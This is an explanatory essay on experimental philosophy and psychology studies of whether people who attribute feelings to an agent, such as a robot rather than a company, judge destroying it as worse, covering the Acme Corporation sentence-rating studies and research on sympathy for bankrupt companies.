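# Does attributing consciousness to an agent make people care more about it? Evidence from judgements about destroying it

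## What is the claim that attributed consciousness raises moral concern?

People seem to think it worse to take apart a machine that appears to feel than to break up a company, even if the company can plan, decide and pursue its aims far more capably. Psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who study ordinary judgements with surveys and experiments) have proposed that this is because people attribute experiences to the machine but not to the company, and care more about things they believe can feel. This claim is about human judgement, so it could be true even if no machine has ever felt anything.

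### Basic terms

A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. No definition has satisfied everyone, so philosophers usually use examples. *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection* (Phelan and Waytz, 2012) gives the pang of hunger and the taste of pastrami, and distinguishes these from mere responsiveness. A lobster waking from sedation regains consciousness in the sense that it responds to its surroundings again, but whether it feels pain is a separate and disputed question.

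An attribution is a person's judgement that something has a mental state or capacity, whether or not it does. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) treat the existence of other minds as a matter of perception because nobody can inspect another mind directly. Two visitors to a patient in a vegetative state may disagree about whether the patient is conscious, and brain scans may not settle the disagreement.

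A moral patient is a being, such as a child or a dog, that others can wrong and whose interests count for its own sake. Smashing a Roomba may well be wrong, but the philosopher Willem van der Deijl points out that the victim is the owner. Similarly, breaking up a company can ruin its staff and investors, who are moral patients, so a person may call it very wrong without caring about the company itself. Moral concern is how far a person treats something as a moral patient, and researchers often measure it by asking how wrong it would be to harm or destroy the thing.

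A moral agent can do right or wrong and bear responsibility for it. An ordinary adult is both an agent and a patient, while a newborn is only a patient. Some agents may not be patients. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without having any experiences. An obvious candidate is a group agent, an organised group such as a company or a court that people treat as having its own aims and making its own decisions. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people will say a company believes something but are reluctant to say it feels depressed.

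When capitalised, Experience means the perceived capacity to feel, as in pain, fear and pleasure, and Agency means the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself. *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young) illustrates Agency without much Experience with a robot that forms complex goals but feels little, and the reverse with a human baby. Having Agency in this sense does not make something a moral agent. A chess program may seem to plan superbly, but people don't hold it morally responsible for its moves.

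### From the intentional stance to the phenomenal stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from physics, as when one billiard ball rolls towards another. Someone who takes the design stance predicts from what a thing is for, so the owner of an alarm clock can expect it to ring at the set time without knowing how it works inside. Neither stance helps much against a chess computer, and a player does better to take the intentional stance. This means treating the machine as a rational opponent that wants to win, whether or not it really thinks, and asking what such an opponent would do next.

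People adopt this stance easily, and it sometimes misleads them. Theriault and Young describe the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Late in a game that Kasparov was likely to win, Deep Blue made a suicidal rook move that did not fit anything he knew about its design. He was reportedly shaken, and later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose moves in secret. In fact, a bug had made the program pick the move at random.

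Taking the intentional stance toward something does not seem to bring moral concern with it. A player can attribute any number of intentions to a chess computer and still, as Theriault and Young put it, turn it into a toaster once the game gets boring. Dennett had already noticed the reverse case, in which we declare a man insane and stop holding him accountable but still treat him as a person in most respects, including caring about his pain.

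Philip Robbins, a philosopher, and Anthony Jack, a cognitive scientist, tried to fill that gap in 2006 by adding a phenomenal stance, in which one regards something as a subject of experience. In *The genuine problem of consciousness*, Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff say that the intentional stance helps people compete and cooperate, while the phenomenal stance has a special role in social bonding and moral thinking. They also see a tension between regarding something as a feeling being and regarding it as a mechanism. People readily say that a computer "is trying to print" while knowing that it is a machine, but it is harder to think of the computer as both wires and something that suffers. If they are right, this tension matters for the machine in the opening example, because dismantling something means attending to its parts.

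Robbins and Jack link moral concern to how people recognise feelings. *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* (Gough, 2024) reports their view that to regard someone as sad in the full sense, one has to know what sadness is like and feel something of its badness for that person. This takes what they call instinctive empathy, which includes involuntary bodily arousal, as when watching other people's distress is itself distressing. They call suffering "primitively morally compelling" because recognising it already moves the observer, without the need for a separate principle that suffering is bad and one ought to prevent it.

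Brain imaging gives this some support. In one common design, a coloured light tells the participant that either they or a partner is about to receive a painful shock. Parts of the cingulate cortex and the insula respond in both cases, even though the participant can neither see nor hear the partner. Theriault and Young suggest that circuits that originally made people care about their own pain may have come to make them care about other people's. That is a reasonable guess, but shared activity does not show that anyone is motivated to help, and the partner in these studies is always human.

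The phenomenal stance is hard to turn into a testable claim. If taking the stance already includes being moved, it raises moral concern more or less by definition. An experiment needs a notion of attributing consciousness that doesn't include concern, such as a participant's rating of how far a robot can feel pain, which the participant could in principle give without caring about the robot. Gough also doubts that Robbins and Jack measure phenomenal consciousness as philosophers understand it. Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, objects that defenders of the stance often conflate experience with emotion, and Theriault and Young do describe it as attributing "emotional experience".

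### The contrast between psychopathy and autism

Robbins and Jack based part of their case on clinical psychology. They argued that psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, damages emotional empathy (sharing what someone else feels) but spares cognitive empathy (working out what someone else thinks or feels), while autism does the opposite. Two capacities that can fail separately are probably distinct. And if moral concern fails along with emotional empathy but survives when only cognitive empathy is weak, it presumably depends on emotional empathy.

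The early evidence fitted the claim reasonably well. Psychopathic participants showed weak bodily responses to pictures of people in distress but were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, whereas autistic participants showed normal arousal at others' distress. A survey by Kurt Gray and colleagues also found that people with more psychopathic traits perceived less Experience in other beings, while people with more autistic traits perceived less Agency. FORRT's *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the survey, from 2016, which succeeded.

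The autism half now looks doubtful. Studies consistently find lower cognitive empathy in autistic people, but they disagree about emotional empathy. In *Associations among autistic traits, cognitive and affective empathy, and personality traits* (2022), autistic adults scored lower than controls on cognitive empathy but not on emotional empathy overall, although they scored lower on some of its components, including empathic concern. *Empathy and Autism* (2024) reports lower scores on both, with gaps of about 1.1 standard deviations for cognitive empathy, 1.0 for sharing positive emotions and 0.5 for sharing negative ones. Autistic people also varied unusually widely in how much they shared others' emotions. The results conflict partly because, as *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) explains, some studies count anxiety at another's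 suffering as emotional empathy, others count compassion, and others add the two together.

The evidence on psychopathy is also mixed. A 2022 study of prisoners, *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, supports the old picture, as it found almost no relation between scores on the eyes test and scores on a standard psychopathy checklist. But two meta-analyses described in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* found deficits in both cognitive and emotional empathy, with the emotional deficit only slightly larger. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports that Larsen and colleagues found no consistent evidence of any empathy deficit.

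Even a perfect contrast would not have settled the main question. A psychopath might know exactly how much his victim is hurting and not care. He would attribute pain without feeling concern, which is a problem for the claim that attribution produces concern. Robbins and Jack can reply that he attributes pain only by rote, but that would mean the felt response produces the concern, and the belief alone that someone feels may contribute little.

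### The causal hypothesis and its rivals

Stated as a causal claim, the hypothesis has three links:

description of the agent → attributed experience → moral concern

Suppose someone reads about a robot that winces and dreads being switched off. The hypothesis is that the description leads the reader to think the robot has experiences, which in turn leads the reader to judge destroying it as worse. If the hypothesis is right, much of this extra concern should disappear when the reader doesn't think the robot has experiences.

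Another possibility is that moral concern leads people to attribute consciousness. A man who has grown fond of his robot vacuum cleaner may start to see moods in it because he cares about it. Phelan and Waytz describe research on dehumanisation, in which people deny others a full mental life and so find it easier to hurt them, but also use the denial to excuse harm they have already done. Causation may well run both ways, and Phelan and Waytz note that some researchers defend this view.

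It is also possible that neither judgement causes the other. Large eyes, a soft body or a humanlike voice could make an agent seem more conscious and, independently, more lovable. A company has no eyes or body, so comparing it with a robot changes much more than the presence of feelings.

People may instead be responding to another mental capacity that often accompanies experience. A being that dreads being switched off presumably understands what that means and has plans of its own. Kant based moral standing on rationality, and ordinary people could be closer to his view than the phenomenal stance implies. Wyrwa holds, more narrowly, that concern follows attributed emotions, moods and other affects (the "affective stance"), and that experience as such plays no special part.

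A correlation can show that people who see more feeling in an agent also care more about it, or that agents which seem to feel more receive more concern. Each of the rival accounts also predicts this, so finding a correlation does little to favour the hypothesis over them, though finding none would count against it.

Controlled changes to a vignette, a short story that participants read before answering questions, give better evidence of causation. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in, say, one sentence about whether the robot feels pain. If the groups then differ reliably in their concern, the sentence caused the difference. But it may have done so in an unintended way, because participants told that a robot feels pain may also decide that it is cleverer or more like a person. Good studies therefore vary those features separately and ask participants what they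 inferred. To test whether concern leads people to attribute feeling, researchers can change the grounds for concern, leave the description of the agent's mind alone, and see whether attributions of feeling shift.

Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through the middle link, here attributed consciousness. In an invented example, the sentence about pain raises concern by 2 points on a seven-point scale and attributed experience by 3 points. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of attributed experience goes with half a point more concern. In a simple linear model, the indirect effect is the product, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 is the direct effect. Three quarters of the effect would then run through attributed consciousness, but only if the half-point figure is causal. The researcher randomised the sentence and not the attribution,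 so that figure is still a correlation. Tender-hearted readers might both see more feeling in the agent and object more to its destruction, or concern might have come first, and either would give the same numbers. The analysis shows that the data fit the proposed path, but how far it supports a causal reading depends on how well those alternatives can be ruled out.

### Hurting an agent and ending its existence

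Robbins and Jack's argument is about suffering, so it explains fairly directly why someone who thinks a robot can feel pain would object to hurting it. But it does not explain why the same person would object to switching the robot off instantly, painlessly and for good, since an observer would have no distress to share.

The hypothesis needs a further assumption to explain concern about painless destruction. People might think of the pleasures the agent will miss, assume that anything with experiences wants to go on having them, or simply feel that it is wrong to dispose of a conscious being. If they assume the agent wants to go on having experiences, the capacity to want a future matters as much as the capacity to feel, so Agency is relevant again.

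Some evidence suggests that people do separate the two judgements. The terms Experience and Agency come from a survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007), in which participants compared babies, robots, God and other characters. Reluctance to harm a character correlated with its perceived Experience. Theriault and Young report that wanting to save a character from destruction correlated with both Experience and Agency. These are correlations, but they suggest that a finding about pain does not necessarily apply to killing. Theriault and Young also borrow a case from the novelist Douglas Adams, in which a cow bred to want to be eaten recommends its own cuts to a diner. The cow consents clearly and rationally, but the diner is appalled and asks for a salad.

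The distinction between causing an agent pain and ending its existence matters most when a comparison includes a company. Most people think dissolving a company does not hurt the company, but a story about destroying a robot or an animal easily suggests pain even if it mentions none. If researchers ask only which act is worse, they may therefore be measuring objections to cruelty. To test whether attributing experience to an agent makes people care about its continued existence, they have to describe a painless ending, and participants have to believe it is painless.

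## Do people think that group agents can feel?

Comparing a dismantled machine with a dissolved company tests the hypothesis only if people think that the company has no experiences. If they partly believe that it does, any difference in their moral concern needs another explanation. Researchers have mostly studied whether people attribute experiences to companies by showing them short sentences about a company and asking how natural the sentences sound.

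### The Acme Corporation studies

This line of work started with Knobe and Prinz's 2008 paper. In its best-known study, participants rated ten sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation, on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states that philosophers don't usually think require experience, such as believing that the firm's profit margin would rise or intending to release a product in January. The other five attributed experiences, such as feeling great joy, feeling excruciating pain and vividly imagining a purple square.

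Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009), give average ratings of 5.2 to 6.6 for beliefs, intentions and similar states, and 2.1 to 4.7 for experiences. They retested the ten sentences with 51 students in Pittsburgh and found a similar gap, with averages of 5.6 to 6.5 and 1.6 to 4.0. The sentences about pain and the purple square had the lowest averages, at 1.6 each. Bryce Huebner, in *Genuinely collective emotions*, reports that he and two colleagues also replicated the effect, so there is little doubt that people rate the two kinds of sentence differently.

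The ratings are harder to interpret, because a sentence can sound weird without being false. The one about the purple square would sound a little odd even with a person's name in it. Knobe (2011), in *Finding the mind in the body*, says that people regarded the sentences about corporate joy and depression as completely wrong, "sometimes laughably so", but ratings on a scale from weird to natural can't really show that.

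Knobe and Prinz asked about feelings more directly in another study. Participants read about a chair to which a sorceress had given a mind, so that it could think, plan, make requests and complain when people got its requests wrong. The average answer to whether the chair could feel happy or sad was 5.6 on a seven-point scale. For Acme, the average was 1.8. This is probably the paper's best evidence that people deny feelings to a company, because the question was about what Acme can feel rather than how a sentence sounds.

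Knobe and Prinz also concluded that people can't simply be judging by physical resemblance to humans, since a chair looks nothing like one. People may instead deny feelings to anything made up of other agents. But an enchanted chair resembles a fairy-tale character, and participants may have expected it to have emotions for that reason. An enchanted corporation would have been a fairer comparison. Knobe and Prinz raise that possibility but had no data on it.

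Knobe and Prinz also ran a study about fish that bears on moral concern. Some participants explained why a person might want to know whether a fish can feel, and others why a person might want to know whether it can remember. Answers about feeling tended to concern how one ought to treat the fish, while answers about memory tended to concern what the fish would do. Knobe and Prinz therefore connect experience with being a moral patient, and beliefs, desires and intentions with being a moral agent. The study shows that people see why feeling would matter morally, but not that they would care more about a fish if they came to think it could feel. It also didn't cover companies.

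### "Upset" and "feeling upset"

Knobe and Prinz suspected that people would accept that a company is upset but not that it *feels* upset. In their view, the word "feeling" implies that the state involves experience. The ratings seemed to support this. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9. Ratings for regret dropped similarly, from 6.1 to 2.8.

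Sytsma and Machery noticed that the versions without "feeling" also mention what Acme is upset about or what it regrets, which may be why they sound natural. So they moved this detail to the versions with "feeling", comparing, for example, "feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" with plain "upset". The versions with "feeling" now sounded more natural, although the difference was not statistically significant for regret (p = .15) and only marginally significant for upset (p = .059).

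Sytsma and Machery switched which sentences included the detail instead of holding it constant, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of the word "feeling" either. Together, however, the two studies cover every combination of the word and the detail.

| State attributed to Acme | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Upset, with detail | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
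| Upset, no detail | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Regret, with detail | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Regret, no detail | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) |

If we take the figures at face value, the word "feeling" lowers the rating in every row by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and the added detail raises it by 1.1 to 2.9. Both could therefore matter, and the detail probably matters more. But this is only a rough guide, because the figures in each row come from different participants in different places, and "Acme Corporation regrets" is hardly a complete sentence.

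Adam Arico ran the comparison properly in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010). He wrote twelve items about groups, including McDonald's, a sorority, the FBI and a battalion. Each came with and without a word such as "feeling", and with and without context. In one version, for example, the Giants, an American football team, "felt proud", and in another they "felt proud after they won the Super Bowl". Other participants saw the same sentences with a person's name in place of the group's.

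Ratings did not differ reliably between sentences with "feeling" and those without it. Context affected the ratings for groups, whether or not the sentence mentioned feeling, but not for individuals. Only about thirty people rated the group sentences, so the study could have missed a modest effect of "feeling". Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hear the word as a claim about experience and therefore reject it.

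The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested another explanation to Arico: both versions attribute an experience. Some of the items fit this. In one pair, the battalion is "feeling excruciating pain" in one version and "in excruciating pain" in the other, and it is difficult to see how anyone could be in excruciating pain without feeling it. If Kriegel is right, Arico compared two ways of attributing a feeling, and the original gap between believing that profits will rise and experiencing great joy remains.

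In a further experiment, Sytsma and Machery described the company as having something that works like depression. In their vignette, a stockbroker tells investors that depression is a fall in activity after a bad situation, which leaves time to reflect on mistakes and change plans. Acme fits this description because its departments halt their projects when cash runs low and consider what they have been doing wrong. The broker concludes either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The 48 students gave these conclusions average ratings of 4.1 and 4.0, so "feeling" made no visible difference. The sample was small, but it would almost certainly have revealed a gap as large as the one Knobe and Prinz had found for "upset".

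In the plain list of sentences, "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" had averaged 1.9. The students and the task were different there, so the comparison doesn't show that describing the right kind of organisation makes corporate depression more believable. People in finance also call markets and share prices depressed without meaning anything psychological. Sytsma and Machery suspect that participants thought the broker was redefining the word, and that only some were willing to go along with it.

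### Why a company might seem unable to feel

Sytsma and Machery's more basic objection is that companies and individuals differ in what they do. People associate joy with smiling and laughing, and depression with insomnia, changes in appetite and headaches. Acme can do none of this, but it can do most of what people associate with intending to release a product. So someone without the philosophical concept of experience might give exactly the ratings that Knobe and Prinz obtained.

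To illustrate this, they had 22 students rate sentences about behaviour. Building a factory and suing a competitor sounded natural for Acme, at 6.7 and 6.2. Having insomnia got 2.0, while eating a burrito and the sentence in which Acme "was murdered during a mugging attempt yesterday" both got 1.2. The gap between what companies do and what only individuals do was about as large as the gap between beliefs and feelings. These results show that ratings of this kind can fall very low for reasons unconnected with consciousness.

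Knobe and Prinz anticipated some of this. They asked readers to imagine that Microsoft responds to a shortage of cash much as Acme does in the broker's story, and argued that a company could easily have a state that plays the role of depression. Sytsma and Machery reply that this possibility matters only if participants assume that Acme actually works that way, and there is no reason to think they do. Participants may also think of depression in more bodily terms, as something that keeps a person awake at night.

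The experience that people are most willing to attribute to Acme gives the objection some support. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the ten sentences, "a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" had an average rating of 4.0, compared with 2.9 for great joy and 1.6 for pain. Knobe and Prinz had also been surprised by the high rating for this sentence and tested it again. The version with "experiencing" averaged 2.9, and a version with "feeling" averaged 3.9, which fits poorly with their view of the word "feeling". They thought the original rating may have been high by chance. But an urge to advertise is the only one of the five experiences that obviously corresponds to something companies do, so Sytsma and Machery would expect it to be rated highest.

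Arico finds Sytsma and Machery's explanation puzzling, because a difference between companies and people doesn't obviously explain why people treat two statements about the same company differently. But Sytsma and Machery can answer that different mental states go with different behaviour, and a company can produce the behaviour that goes with only some of them.

If they are right, the ratings don't show that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, which is what Knobe and Prinz set out to show. The dismantling comparison only requires that people deny that Acme can feel, and someone who says that Acme can't feel joy because it can't smile is still denying that. However, the objection does add behaviour to the list of differences between a company and a robot.

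The other explanations have trouble with at least one case. Knobe (2011) suggests that companies lack the right sort of body, but people were willing to say that an enchanted chair could feel, and it has no flesh either. In an article for *Scientific American*, Knobe says that God and Google drew the same pattern of answers. If this is right, being made up of other agents can't be the full explanation, because God isn't made up of other agents. Arico proposes that certain cues lead people to classify something as an agent, and that this classification disposes them to attribute experiences to it. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, lists the cues as facial features, interactive behaviour and distinctive ways of moving. That would explain why people don't normally attribute experiences to a company, which has no face and doesn't move. It would not by itself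 explain why they so readily attribute beliefs to it, and on Arico's version of the model the two kinds of attribution should go together.

Another worry is that writers' expectations may bias the sentences. Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben (2012) repeated the central part of the ten-sentence study but had undergraduates write the sentences about groups. They randomly gave each undergraduate one of two opposing hypotheses about what people would say, then had online participants rate the sentences. The ratings tended to favour whichever hypothesis the writer had received. Undergraduates may be more careless than professional researchers, and the experiment doesn't show that Knobe and Prinz's own sentences were biased. But a researcher who expects people to reject corporate experience may think of purple squares, while one who expects them to accept it may think of a team's pride after a victory.

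### The company or the people in it

People might also accept a sentence about a group's feelings because they take it to be about the members. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally understand attributions of mental states to groups this way. They call this reading distributive because it distributes the state among the members. For example, when reading Arico's sentence about a battalion in excruciating pain after an attack, most readers will picture wounded soldiers, and few will picture the battalion as an additional sufferer.

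Phelan and colleagues use this argument against the view that people see a deep divide between thinking and feeling, on which a thing without a suitable body can think but not feel. If "Acme believes that its profit margin will soon increase" is a remark about Acme's managers, its high rating doesn't show that people think a bodiless thing can have beliefs. The low rating for pain may just reflect how hard it is to imagine why everyone at Acme would be in agony at once, rather than a belief that feeling requires a body.

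Their argument has two implications for the dismantling comparison. If people mean the staff whenever they say that a company is upset, they aren't attributing experience to the company itself, so Arico's higher ratings don't weaken the assumption that they deny it experience. But by the same reasoning, people may not think that the company itself has beliefs or plans either. If they see it only as a collection of employees, they may care little about dissolving it because they don't believe there is an agent to destroy.

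Some evidence suggests that people attribute minds to groups themselves, at least for thinking. *The Group Knobe Effect* builds on the finding that people blame others for bad side effects of their actions more readily than they praise them for good ones. People show the same asymmetry when they judge groups, even when the intentions and the blame belong to the group as such and not to its individual members. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, participants who attributed more mind to a group attributed less to its members. If talk of a group's mind were only shorthand for its members' minds, one would expect the two to rise together.

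Neither result is about feeling, and neither is the evidence that people mean such statements literally. Huebner describes unpublished work in which Arico and colleagues asked participants to sort sentences into literal and figurative ones. Participants tended to classify "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true, as they did the equivalent sentence about millionaires. Knobe (2011) describes a brain-imaging study in which sentences about what a company intends activated regions that people use for thinking about other minds, especially the right temporoparietal junction. That makes it less likely that participants were treating the sentences as mere figures of speech. But they could have been thinking about the directors' minds, which would be hard to distinguish on a brain scan from thinking about the mind of the company itself.

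People may well use both readings. They could attribute a plan to the company itself, since a company can carry on with a plan after everyone who drew it up has left, but attribute distress to its staff. That would fit all of these results reasonably well. Testing it would require asking the same people whether a company or its members are planning, and whether that same company or its members are suffering.

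### Culture and the kind of group

Nearly all of these participants were students or online volunteers in Western countries. Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian therefore compared American participants with students in Hong Kong. They had some reason to expect a difference, because earlier research by Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues had found that when people think in terms of agency, Western participants see an individual as more of a single entity than a group is, while East Asian participants do not.

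This study paired each sentence about a group with an otherwise identical one about an individual, to control for the fact that some sentences sound odd whoever they are about. It also used a wider range of groups than just Acme, including the Catholic Church and the pop trio Destiny's Child. Participants in both places were more willing to attribute mental states to individuals than to groups, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. Huebner takes this as a sign that such judgements are malleable, and that they reveal more about people's outlook than about whether groups have minds.

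Language may explain at least part of the difference. Arico notes that all the surveys were in English and that the Hong Kong participants were students on courses taught in English. People are usually less sure what sounds weird in a second language, so they would tend to give more similar scores to everything. But these students may also be more familiar with Western ways of thinking than most people in Hong Kong, so the study could understate the cultural difference. A version in Cantonese that asked directly what a group can feel would be more informative.

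The type of organisation matters too. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) reports four experiments in which participants saw companies as able to have intentions but unable to feel pain, and so had little sympathy for them as victims. They saw a sports team, however, as high in Experience and low in Agency. Participants also perceived more Experience in Google when the researchers presented it in a humanlike way, and senior executives perceived more in companies than other people did. Perhaps executives know their organisations better. They may also feel so much pride and worry about a company that they find it hard to separate its feelings from their own.

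The strongest challenge to the assumption comes from Simone Tang and Kurt Gray, in *Do Companies Think and Feel?* (2023). They propose that people base their idea of an organisation's mind on its members and goals, and conclude from four studies that people can attribute an experiential mind to an organisation. Magnus-Sharpe (2023), in *What happens when we assign human qualities to companies?*, describes two of the vignettes, both about a discount shop. In one, the employees readily express their emotions and the goal is to make customers feel cared for. In the other, the employees are strategic and the goal is to serve customers efficiently. Participants thought the emotional shop had a more humanlike mind.

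When an organisation apologised for doing something wrong, participants in these studies found the apology more sincere, and forgave the organisation more readily, if they thought it had a humanlike mind. Even anger could make an organisation seem more like a person. However, participants also thought that organisations with feelings would be somewhat worse at making money.

So researchers can't assume that people will see any given company as unfeeling. But a distributive reading would also predict the main result. The vignette describes a shop full of emotional people, and participants who say that the shop has feelings may be repeating what they read about the staff. Forgiving a shop is also different from caring whether the shop itself continues to exist. A customer can accept a shop's apology because the staff seem sorry, without thinking that closing the shop would harm anyone except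 the staff.

The assumption is therefore fairly safe for a large, anonymous company that participants know only by its products and plans, at least among Western participants, who have supplied most of the data. It is much weaker for a sports team, an organisation with warm and expressive staff, or a well-known brand that the researchers have made to seem human, and it needs checking before anyone applies it to other cultures. Researchers who compare destroying a robot with dissolving a group should ask their participants how much they think the group itself can feel, and ask separately about its members. Otherwise, the members' distress at losing their jobs might be mistaken for the company's.

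## Is destroying a conscious-seeming agent judged worse than destroying a group agent?

People probably judge destroying a conscious-seeming agent to be worse than destroying a group agent, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would ask some participants how wrong it is to dismantle a machine that appears to feel, and others how wrong it is to dissolve a company. Researchers have instead asked how sorry people feel for a bankrupt company and how many legal rights they would give a company, while philosophers have reported their own intuitions about punishing companies. This evidence fits the idea that people care less about companies because they think companies feel less. But companies also differ from robots in many other ways that could produce similar judgements.

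### Shutting down a polluter

*Zombies Incorporated*, a philosophy paper on the moral standing of companies, comes closest to making this comparison. It compares a man who drives an extremely gas-guzzling car and spreads misinformation about the climate with a coal company that does the same amount of damage and also spreads misinformation. The man may deserve some anger, but killing or mutilating him would be far too harsh. Shutting down the company or splitting it into smaller firms, the nearest corporate equivalents, seems quite appropriate. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that companies have no experiences and only mimic agents like us.

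In another of the paper's examples, a president has to settle a wage dispute between workers who want a 5% rise and companies that want to keep the money for investment. Either decision would satisfy desires to the same extent, and nothing else important depends on it. The paper treats it as obvious that the workers' desires matter more. Nobody's existence is at stake in this example, but guilt can't explain why the companies' desires matter less, because neither side has done anything wrong.

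These are one philosopher's intuitions, but the paper also cites ordinary practice. Few people worry about punishing companies too harshly, and companies can't normally vote. This is decent evidence that most people would accept shutting down the coal company, but weaker evidence that its lack of consciousness is the reason, because the driver it is compared with is also human. Many people might be happy to scrap a polluting robot taxi, even if it seemed to have feelings.

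*Zombies Incorporated* also discusses the philosopher Kenneth Silver's suggestion that companies may be moral patients but may value secure assets and returns for shareholders, rather than life and autonomy as people do. The paper rejects this as a defence of corporate moral standing, because we seem entitled to treat companies worse than people, not just differently. However, the suggestion is quite plausible as a guess about ordinary psychology. People may think that a company has no wish to survive for its own sake, and so loses little when it closes. Their judgements would then depend on what they think the company wants, and its lack of feeling might matter only indirectly.

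### Sympathy for a bankrupt company

Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier report the main experiments on ordinary people's concern for companies in *Corporations are Cyborgs*. In one experiment, participants read about either an entrepreneur or a company. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?*, the entrepreneur or company steals customers' information in the "villain" story, and a crime forces them into bankruptcy in the "victim" story. Participants then rated their anger or sympathy on a five-point scale.

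Participants felt angry at companies that did wrong, but they felt less sympathy for companies than for individuals as victims. In a mediation analysis, the belief that individuals are more capable of pain and suffering accounted for part of this gap in sympathy. The anger suggests that participants weren't simply indifferent to companies. Their much stronger response to companies as wrongdoers than as victims is what one would expect if they thought a company could plan but not feel.

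The bankruptcy story may even give people more reason to feel sorry for the company than for the man. A bankrupt man loses his money but goes on living, whereas a bankrupt company may cease to exist. If participants had seen the company as a being with a life of its own, they might have felt sorrier for it. However, many bankrupt companies reorganise and keep trading, and the story doesn't seem to have said which would happen. People can also think it wrong to destroy something without feeling sympathy for it.

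Rai and Diermeier found no gap in sympathy among senior executives or for the humanlike version of Google, the two cases in which participants had seen more Experience in a company. The sports team, which was high in Experience, also drew more sympathy and less anger than companies did. So people seem to sympathise more with a group when they think it can feel. This is probably the best evidence from group agents that attributed experience matters.

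This evidence has other possible explanations. Participants were not randomly assigned to be executives, and executives may sympathise with a bankrupt company because they have run companies themselves. People may care about sports teams because they are fans. The evidence from the humanlike version of Google is harder to dismiss, but presenting a company as humanlike could make it more likeable as well as seem more able to feel.

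People may feel little sympathy when a company goes bankrupt partly because they dislike companies, whatever they think about a company's capacity to feel. The Association for Psychological Science also describes a brain-imaging study by Mark Plitt, Ricky Savjani and David Eagleman, in which 42 participants read about people and companies doing good, bad and neutral things. Participants felt stronger negative emotions about bad behaviour when a company was responsible, and stronger positive emotions about good behaviour when a person was. When a company did something neutral, such as buying a printer, the brain response resembled the response to bad behaviour.

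### A company or its twenty employees

In the third study of *The Paradox of Group Mind*, Cooley, Payne and colleagues (2017) adapted Rai and Diermeier's bankruptcy story to test whether sympathy for a group depends on how a writer describes it. The 242 online participants read about a successful man, a successful small company, or "20 employees who compose a small company". In each version, hackers broke into private accounts and bankruptcy followed. Participants then rated the victim's capacities and their own sympathy from 0 to 100.

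| Victim | Can experience pain and suffering | Has intentions and goals | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 91 | 92 | 88 |
| 20 employees who compose a small company | 89 | 90 | 85 |
| A small company | 76 | 83 | 72 |

The company received 15 points less sympathy than the man, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, while the employees received nearly as much as he did. Ratings of the capacity to suffer followed the same pattern.

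The company's own scores are surprisingly high, and its average of 76 out of 100 for the capacity to experience pain and suffering is hard to reconcile with the low ratings for Acme. Perhaps the phrase "a small company" made participants think of a handful of people in an office and rate those people's suffering. If so, even the version about the company partly measured sympathy for its members, and a large anonymous corporation might have received much less sympathy.

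In their mediation analysis, Cooley and colleagues found indirect effects through both perceived Experience and perceived Agency. They coded the employees, the man and the company as 1, 2 and 3, and estimated that each step lowered sympathy by 2.8 points through Experience and 1.0 point through Agency. Judging from the averages, sympathy fell by about 6.3 points per step in total, so Experience would account for a little under half of the fall and Agency for about 15%. These shares are rough because the coding makes the two steps equal, when nearly all of the fall in sympathy came between the man and the company. It is also uncertain whether the sympathy or the attribution came first.

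Two earlier studies by the same team measured how much Experience people attribute to groups. In the first, 177 participants rated individuals and groups from 19 categories, including companies, nationalities, animals and robots. Groups averaged 59 out of 100 for Experience and individuals about 77. The gap for Agency was smaller, with groups at 55 and individuals at 65. In the second study, the wording made a large difference. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average Experience rating was 2.7 for "an accounting company comprised of 15 people" and 7.5 for "15 people who compose the accounting company". An individual accountant from the company averaged 6.6. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how warm and competent the company seemed, so stereotypes about cold or incompetent companies probably don't explain it.

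The two versions of the bankruptcy story differ in more than wording, though. When the victims are 20 employees, the hackers break into their private accounts, so a reader could easily imagine 20 people losing their savings. The company version doesn't mention 20 people, as Tang and Gray (2021) point out in *Feeling empathy for organizations*. They also object more generally that earlier researchers compared one person with many, or a chief executive with a whole organisation.

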